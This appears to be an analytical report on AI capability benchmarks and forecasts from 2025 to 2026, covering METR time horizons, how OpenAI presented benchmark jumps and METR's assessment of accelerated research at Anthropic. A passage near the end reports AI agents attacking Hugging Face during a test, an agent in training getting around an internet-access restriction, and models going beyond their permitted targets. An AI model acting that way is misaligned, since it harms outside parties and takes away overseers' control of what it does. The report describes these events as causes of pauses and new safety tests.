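Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours is too low in four of the six cases, so she had good reason to raise it even if METR's estimate was quite inaccurate. Her new figure is higher than every value in the table, which makes it harder to justify from the trend alone. Reaching it would take a doubling time closer to METR's January estimate of 89 days, which gives about 160 hours when starting from 12.

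Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. She argued that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour, because most big software projects are collections of smaller pieces that a team can divide up. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from knowing the bigger picture, and because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

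By November, The Information's rounded figure for the best models was one human work week, or about 40 hours. The figure is second-hand and probably based on different tasks, but it is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below her revised guess. She seems to have been right to raise her forecast, but may have raised it too much.

Cotra hardly changed the forecast with the most serious implications. In January, she had put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. She still considered full automation much more likely within three or five years, because models remained worse than people at research judgement and creativity. But she wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend she could use to rule it out.

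### How Opus 4.6 changed a published forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also brought forward its forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", which it defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

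The update gives four reasons:

- The group switched to METR's TH1.1 suite.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.
- It shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thinks a model needs to reach the milestone, though the milestone's definition stayed the same. The group doesn't say how much of the 18-month shift comes from this, but a simplified calculation gives a rough estimate. If the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour and growth is steady, reaching three years of work takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. The faster pace saves 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one year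 saves another 6, bringing the total to 44. If the lower requirement is applied first, it saves almost 9 months and the faster pace saves between 16 and 17. The lower requirement therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the change, depending on the order. The group's own model assumes that growth speeds up over time, which gives earlier dates and might give a different split.

Lifland's forecast supports the view that the pace mattered more. His date moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, and the update mentions no change in the horizon he requires. The comparison is imperfect. His date was further away to begin with, so the same change of pace would move it by more months.

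The pace also looked faster because METR switched suites in January, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 on largely the same models. The forecasters were therefore learning, in part, that earlier progress had been faster than they thought.

Opus 4.6 also affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, first as a new point on the trend and then as a reason to lower the requirement. This is fair if he was impressed by using the model or seeing what others had built with it, but if he was impressed mainly by its horizon, he counted the same noisy measurement twice. The update does cite evidence from outside METR's suite, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reaching more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. It also mentions that some researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research even sooner than the group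 does, but the group gives this little weight because many others expect it later.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the "broken" chart

In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Faster, Please! describes a "classic" brouhaha on X the following weekend, in which one enthusiastic user suggested that AI was taking off. Another joked that horizons would reach 580 times the age of the universe. Reaching that length from 16 hours would take about 52 doublings, or a little over 17 years at one doubling every four months.

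In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus compared this kind of extrapolation to expecting a baby that doubled in size in four months to keep doubling until it leaves for college. He argued that shortages of energy or chips could slow AI progress, as could problems whose answers can't be formally checked. The comparison is a good argument against extending the line for decades, but it has little bearing on the next year. Kinniment and colleagues later estimated a doubling every 3.6 months across METR's two most recent suites, which gives no sign that growth stopped soon after Mythos.

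Marcus also called Wildeford's worry about a "broken" chart a red herring, since a stricter success threshold would leave room to measure better models. The two were largely addressing different claims. Wildeford, at least as Marcus describes him, was criticizing the test suite, and METR's own warning about the 16-hour limit supports him. Marcus was answering people who thought the model could now do almost anything. A suite can be too easy to measure a model's 50% horizon even though the model is too unreliable to replace a programmer.

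Marcus's best evidence was a graph by Ramez Naam in which Mythos was not far off the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many more tests than METR's software tasks. Marcus also guessed that the model would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from online freelance work.

Even on METR's chart, the new point should have surprised few people who had accepted the previous one. Starting at 12 hours and doubling every four months, the trend reaches about 20 hours after three months, so METR's "at least 16" was compatible with the trend continuing.

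### Five kinds of reaction

The reactions to the four models fall into five kinds, although some people belong in more than one row.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Alarm or humour | The "mom come pick me up" post; the joke about the age of the universe |
| A changed forecast | Greenblatt after GPT-5; Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland after Opus 4.6 |
| Changed work | The Anthropic safety researcher who announced a new direction |
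| An attack on the method | The 444-billion-minute calculation; Marcus on the 50% threshold |
| A plea for caution | Rein and Becker on Opus 4.6; METR on the upper limit for Opus 4.5 |

The people urging caution mostly worked at METR and had seen how much the measurement depended on a few tasks. Most readers had seen only the chart. Some of those who were cautious about the number still believed in the trend. Cotra described the measurement as very noisy but more than quadrupled her forecast. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in January that he still believed in the core results, though in the same note he complained about people who overstated the results' precision.

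The forecasters are the easiest to evaluate because they published numbers before and after the new evidence. Nobody can check a joke against later events. Criticism of the method can be checked, but showing that a measurement is poor doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than the chart suggests. The 444-billion-minute post, for instance, gives reasons to think it is better and reasons to think it is worse.

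It takes stronger evidence to justify changing research projects than changing a forecast. Cotra could revise her estimate again the following month without losing anything, whereas a researcher who abandons a project may lose months of work. But waiting is risky for someone whose research would be useful only if it were finished before much stronger AI arrived, so they might reasonably change direction after a modest rise in the probability of fast progress.

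### When is a large update reasonable?

How far a new point should move someone depends on what they expected beforehand, how sure they were, and how precise the measurement is. If both kinds of uncertainty are roughly bell-shaped on the chart's log scale, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + w × (measurement − old estimate), where w = s₀² / (s₀² + s²)

Here s₀ and s are the uncertainties (standard deviations) of the old estimate and the measurement. The weight w is near 1 when the measurement is much more precise than the old estimate, and near 0 when it is much less precise.

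Opus 4.6 is a good example. Lee puts its 12-hour horizon at twice that of GPT-5.2, the leading model two months earlier. Someone extending the recent trend from GPT-5.2's 6 hours might have expected about 8. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is 3.6 doublings wide, so s is about 0.93 doublings. If this person was 95% sure that the true value was within a factor of two of 8 hours, then s₀ is about 0.51 and w is 0.23. They should now believe in a horizon of a little under 9 hours. If they had been much less sure, and allowed for a factor of four, w would be 0.55 and the new estimate would be 10 hours. (The real interval is lopsided, so these figures are approximate.)

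Neither person should simply adopt the 12-hour headline figure. A second measurement that agreed would help, but only if its errors were independent of the first's. With two independent, equally noisy results of 12 hours, the more confident person's estimate would rise to a little over 9 hours. Running the same model on the same tasks again would add much less, because the same unusual tasks would distort both results. Cotra's compiler and browser and the revenue from Claude Code do not give a time horizon, but they deserve weight because they do not depend on which long tasks METR included.

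Sometimes a modest result justifies a large change in expectations because it rules something out. Greenblatt had taken seriously the possibility that models would reach eight hours by August 2025. METR's first interval for GPT-5 ended at 4.5 hours, so the result counted heavily against that scenario even though the estimate was close to the long-run trend. The revised interval reaches eight hours, which weakens the case against the scenario but doesn't eliminate it, since eight hours is still an unlikely value within that interval.

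Outsiders learn more from an alarmed post by a member of laboratory staff if its author used to be sceptical. In his response to METR's November report on Anthropic, Zvi argues that people with inside information had long been saying that powerful AI was close, so nobody should be surprised when they say it again.

### Do the posts show what staff think?

The public record can't show how typical these reactions were. The two Anthropic posts drew attention from journalists and other users because the posts were striking. An employee who found the same data point roughly as expected had no reason to post about it, and few people would have shared such a post. The forecasters aren't a random sample either, because people who publish forecasts tend to care more than most about AI timelines.

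Interviews capture the views of people who would not have posted them online. Kevin Roose, for example, interviewed staff at METR, who gave a wide range of odds on an intelligence explosion. But METR's staff measure models, and people who build them may see things differently.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal Slack votes at Anthropic in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October 2026. METR, which was studying the company at the time, regarded these answers as very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into them and because one person's speedup does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace.

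The votes were about speed at work, so they don't show how staff felt about a new point on METR's chart or whether it changed their plans. OpenAI's survey of what its research staff would give up to keep their coding agents has the same limitation. A more useful survey would collect forecasts from a random sample of employees shortly before a model's result came out and again a few weeks later. It would include people who changed their minds without saying so and people who didn't change them.

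Staff may also have good reasons for alarm that they cannot share, because they can see unreleased models and internal results, much of which companies keep secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders who read a frightened post by a laboratory employee often can't tell whether the employee has seen something new or is reacting to the same noisy data point as everyone else.

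## How do companies present jumps, and what do they change because of them?

A company that launches a model chooses which test results to publish and which older models to compare it with. These choices can greatly change how large a jump looks. In OpenAI's launch table of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 92 percentage points on the ARC-AGI-3 test. When both models used the same harness, the lead was 55 points.

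### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to discover them by trying things. People can solve all the games, and about 500 members of the public played them to provide a human baseline. A model scores well if it finishes the levels in few actions compared with those people.

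OpenAI claimed in its 3 September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
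| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the Provider Adapter. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

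### What the second harness adds

The adapter mainly improves the model's memory. OpenAI had explained the problem five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

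OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and instead of dropping old text, it used compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

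OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and any developer who pays for its models can turn them on, so they are not a trick for passing one test. But ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the plainer harness too. That harness gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

The 62.7% is therefore more useful for comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% better indicates what a customer could get from Astra on games like these. A good harness can also greatly raise a rival's score. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built one that let Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the leaderboard, clear every level.

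OpenAI's table listed Astra at 99.9%, Opus 5 at 30.2% and Sol at 7.8%. Astra had used OpenAI's harness and Sol the Standard one, which a reader could learn only from a footnote about Astra's two settings. Switching Astra to OpenAI's harness accounts for 37 points of its 92-point lead over Sol. OpenAI already had a score of 38.3% for Sol with the same two settings, which would have made the lead about 62 points, although that score came from the public games and Astra's from a semi-private set. Astra was far better than the older Sol by any of these comparisons.

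The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% and left out the harness, which was disclosed in a footnote. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), published on launch day, gave both numbers and explained the difference in its first paragraph.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, and found that on the adapter Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack, and ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

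### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI kept editing its launch table after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes false claims, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because someone had used a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. A later version of the table restored the original scores for both Fable 5.1 and Sol.

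OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have a few percentage points of noise and that it was correcting the table to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were normal, since the model and its settings are often still changing days before a launch. The edits don't settle the matter, because some favoured Astra but others raised two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test.

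One change between the draft OpenAI sent to journalists and the published post was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which went from 98.6% to 99.9%. ARC Prize's adapter scores were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the best of the six results. OpenAI says in the post that every score is the highest at any effort level.

Picking the best result adds a small upward bias. If a model is equally good at all six levels and each measured score has a random error of about two points, the highest of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. That hardly matters next to a 55-point jump, but it could easily change which of two models with similar scores appears to be ahead.

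OpenAI did publish some results in which another model outscored Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. That result is in a table near the end of the post, while the opening paragraphs cover only tests on which Astra did best.

### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the o3 it released

Customers never got the version of o3 that had set the records. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize presented the model's results at the same event. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test made of visual puzzles. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. When OpenAI let o3 use 172 times as much computing power, making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six, the score rose to 87.5%. By ARC Prize's later price estimates, this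 cost $4,560 per puzzle instead of $26.

ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating, but also that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. It disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the test's public training puzzles. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much this training had helped.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one that had scored 87.5%, adapted for chat and other products and with less computing power per question. The released model had not been trained directly on the ARC puzzles. Its 53% was still more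 than ten times GPT-4o's score, but the gain over GPT-4o was only a little over half of what the 87.5% had suggested.

OpenAI's chart for the mathematics test FrontierMath, reproduced by The Decoder, shows 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the previous best model. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said during the announcement that the company had reached "over 25%" internally with aggressive use of computing power. Epoch AI, which created the test, measured the released o3 at about 10%. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so the discrepancy doesn't show that OpenAI invented its higher figure. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmarks more closely.

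The choice of o3 score then affected how GPT-5 looked. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives 26.3% for GPT-5 on FrontierMath and 15.8% for o3, an improvement of more than ten points. Compared with the 25.2% reported for o3 in December, GPT-5's gain would have been about one point. The December and August runs may have used different settings and problems, so this second comparison is rough. But someone who remembered the December chart and someone who saw only the August table could reasonably have disagreed about whether GPT-5 was a jump.

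### Who owned the FrontierMath problems?

In January 2025, many mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath learned that OpenAI had paid for it. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* says most contractors had expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers private and to be the only one running the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions. Epoch was finalising a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before announcing the test in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and even then it did not explain who owned the problems.

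OpenAI's access to the answers does not mean that it trained o3 on them. Epoch's lower score for the released model doesn't show that it did, either, because that model differed from the December one and had less computing power. But readers of the December chart were less able to judge the result, because they would have assumed that no AI company had seen FrontierMath. Disclosure has since improved, and a note under Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now mentions both the funding and the access.

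### The GPT-5 bar charts

During the GPT-5 livestream on 7 August 2025, OpenAI showed bar charts with incorrect bar heights or labels. One chart compared models on SWE-bench Verified, the test built from real software problems, on which GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3 scored 69.1%. o3's bar was the same height as one for 30.8% and shorter than one for 52.8% (FlowingData, 2025). If the other bars were to scale, GPT-5's bar was about 2.4 times as tall as o3's, when it should have been only 8% taller.

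In a second chart, about how often models deceive users, GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0 but was shorter than one labelled 47.4. PC Gamer reports that the correct figure was 16.5%, which matched the bar's original height, so the wrong label made GPT-5 look worse to anyone who read it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed tired staff working late and said that the written launch post was accurate, according to VentureBeat. One error favoured GPT-5 and the other hurt it, which fits that explanation better than a plan to exaggerate the results.

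Even the correct SWE-bench figures left out 23 of the 500 problems, because they did not run reliably on OpenAI's systems. GPT-5's score on the full test would have been between 71.5% and 76.1%, depending on how it did on those 23. OpenAI left out the same problems for o3, so its comparison of the two models was fair, but comparing GPT-5 with a rival model that had attempted all 500 was less reliable.

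### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, the company told the industry to stop relying on the benchmark.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress. It checked the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. It also found contamination, meaning that some of the problems and their solutions had ended up in models' training data.

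The percentages imply that OpenAI checked about 138 problems and found at least 82 faulty ones, or 16% of the whole test. If a faulty problem rejected every correct answer, a perfect programmer would score less than 84%. The real limit is higher, because a faulty problem may accept some correct solutions. Still, 80.9% was close to the highest score the test could measure, and a reader who took the flattening line for a slowdown in AI would have been misled by a defect in the test. Contamination instead inflates scores, because a model can remember answers.

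These error rates come from OpenAI's own audit. OpenAI sells coding models that compete on this test, so it could gain from retiring a benchmark on which it was falling behind. But it had also helped to make the test it was criticising. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* separately labels the test "Flawed", which makes the main finding easier to trust.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew its support for that test too in July 2026, again after its own audit. Its launch table for Astra includes neither test. Changing preferred tests this often may be responsible, but readers can no longer follow results on one test from model to model.

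### Do companies compete for time horizons?

The Indian Express claims that OpenAI and Anthropic fight over time-horizon scores, but it gives no examples. If the rivalry were intense, we would expect the companies to advertise their scores. OpenAI's launch table for Astra has 40 rows, and none is a METR time horizon. The detailed tables that OpenAI published for developers with GPT-5 don't include one either.

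This is only weak evidence against the claim. METR needs a week or two to test each model, so the result may not be ready for a launch. A company cannot choose METR's harness or report the best of several runs, which makes the time horizon less convenient for marketing than most tests. AI companies give METR free computing credits, so it depends on them to some extent, but it takes no money from them.

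The evidence that companies compete on other tests is much better. OpenAI trained the first o3 on ARC puzzles and worked out why a later model was doing badly on ARC-AGI-3. Forlini notes that leading a benchmark helps a company win customers and hire researchers. She also recalls that Meta was accused in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal version the public could not use. Meta denied it, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

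### What changes inside a company

A surprising public score can lead a company to change how it tests a model rather than the model itself. Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was low enough to puzzle OpenAI's staff, who studied the model's attempts, found the missing memory and advised developers to change their settings. ARC Prize now reports results for both harnesses.

Astra's launch is a documented case of test results affecting a release. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of danger that call for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI found that Astra met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from flaws found in the previous three months.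 Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%.

Experts also found that Astra, without its usual safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected web browsers. OpenAI therefore launched a version that refuses to write even a demonstration of an attack, and planned to relax this restriction gradually for defenders. The browser result was probably more important than any score, because a perfect score on known flaws doesn't show that a model can find new ones, but OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave each piece of evidence.

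The new safeguards were a response to what Astra could do, while most of the pauses in summer and autumn 2026 were responses to what models had done. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

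None of these reports gives a new point on a public capability chart as the reason for a change. A higher score shows that a model has become more capable, but not which safeguard is missing. When an agent escapes its restrictions, the company can see where they failed and has to fix that before it can safely continue. Charts may still influence budgets or research plans in ways companies never announce. The clearest public example of someone changing plans after a new METR result is still the post by one Anthropic safety researcher after Opus 4.5.

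The Hugging Face attack also led OpenAI to build a benchmark that tests whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI put this result near the top of Astra's launch post. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month later, which suggests that a perfect safety score for one model is poor evidence about the next.

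## Was the acceleration reported in 2026 real?

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in the previous twelve months. Each jump on METR's chart depended on one model and a few long tasks, and most of the jump at Claude Opus 4.5 disappeared when METR measured again. The new claim is harder to dismiss because it concerns a bend in a line through many models, and because METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data before making it.

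### How to estimate a bend

The line shows the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how much the line bends, a researcher picks a break date, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the score rises twice as many points a year after the break. METR got a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) with a break in October 2025.

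This ratio can mislead. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months from April 2024 to October 2026 and gains exactly one point a month, except that the April 2026 model adds six extra points, which all later models keep. The extra points imitate the jump from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, whose size is given in the title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The company's underlying pace never changes, but the slope ratio depends on the break date and on whether the two lines have to meet.

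| Break date | Two separate lines | Second line starts where the first ends |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| October 2025 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| April 2026 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

A single large jump is therefore enough to produce a ratio of 1.6 at METR's break date, which is inside METR's confidence interval.

Later models can help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace. In the invented series, fitting two separate lines just after the jump, with the break in October 2025, would give a ratio of 1.9. Six months later, the same method would give 1.6, because the newer models gained only the usual amount. If the change of pace were lasting, the ratio would stay high as new models arrived.

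Another safeguard is to test which curve best predicts data that the researcher has held back. Epoch AI used this method for its April 2026 finding that progress in programming and mathematics had sped up. It compared a straight line with alternatives such as a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which began to arrive in 2024, whereas METR reports a later acceleration. There is much less data to hold back for a test of that one, because it covers only a year of models after October 2025.

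### Anthropic's estimates before November

Anthropic had been publishing estimates of its own acceleration for months, in risk reports and in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

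According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. The published report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Luisa Rodriguez, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, says METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was true but gave readers little indication of how close the figure was to 2.

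According to Zvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, Infobae reports. These estimates mostly use the same models, so they don't independently confirm one another.

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is still informative, because we would expect the figure to fall if Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he says the internal models rule that out. The Indian Express lists three of these internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October.

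Researchers who add internal models to a chart have to use the same kind of date for every model. If they plot the older models at their release dates and the newest at the end of their training, the newest will be a few months too far to the left, and the line will look too steep.

Model 2 also shows that the index can fit a particular model badly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. Yet Anthropic called it somewhat more capable, and it did much better on a test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, on which Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%. Zvi guesses that Anthropic left out some general skills because it built Model 2 only for internal use. If so, the AECI underrates the kind of model that would do most to speed up research.

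### How fragile is the 1.9?

METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez says almost every version showed progress at about twice the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Both can be right, since most results could be close to 2 with a few unusual versions at either end. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the finding does not hold for every reasonable choice of method, benchmarks and models.

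The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to Rodriguez, METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than they did.

The philosopher Toby Ord used a different method and also found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. He set Mythos aside, arguing that it came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. When Mythos Preview came out, Forecasting AI Futures had also raised the possibility that progress would slow again once Anthropic's use of computing power returned to its trend. Leaks had suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from the smaller tier, reportedly fit the old trend.

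Ord's argument is a strong objection to inferring an acceleration from the curve alone. In the invented series above, a jump like the one at Mythos accounts for two thirds of the difference between a ratio of 1 and 1.9. But a ratio of 1.4 is still an acceleration, and METR also used evidence other than the curve.

### What METR looked at besides the curve

METR had access to Anthropic's records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, and to data on how efficiently the company turned computing power into better models. It also read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld information in only a few cases, when it considered the information too sensitive.

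The simplest explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic's computing power started growing faster, but METR is confident from the compute records that it did not. Anthropic was using more and more computing power, but steady growth would help keep the line rising at its old slope, not bend it upwards. METR's finding doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company can put an unusually large share of its computing power into one model without increasing the total any faster.

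METR also considered other causes. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it continued. The timing also suggests that AI was responsible, because the line bends in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. In interviews, researchers said Claude sped up their work. One said that Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

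In Slack votes, staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these votes little weight, but the interviews and surveys together were at least consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval for the curve because METR also allowed for the possibility that the AECI might be a poor measure or the earlier period an unfair comparison.

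METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounted for 0.72 of the increase, and without it the pace would have risen only to about 1.2. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Its staff still disagreed after seeing the data, though most of those working on the project accepted the estimate of about two. Their change of mind makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for.

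METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated what new models could do in practice. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

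### The evidence nobody else can check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic's redactions took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. They covered the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose when a finding depended on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help competitors, whose faster progress would increase the risks that worried METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say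 exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

The redactions affect how far outsiders can trust each part of the finding. In reply to Ord, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

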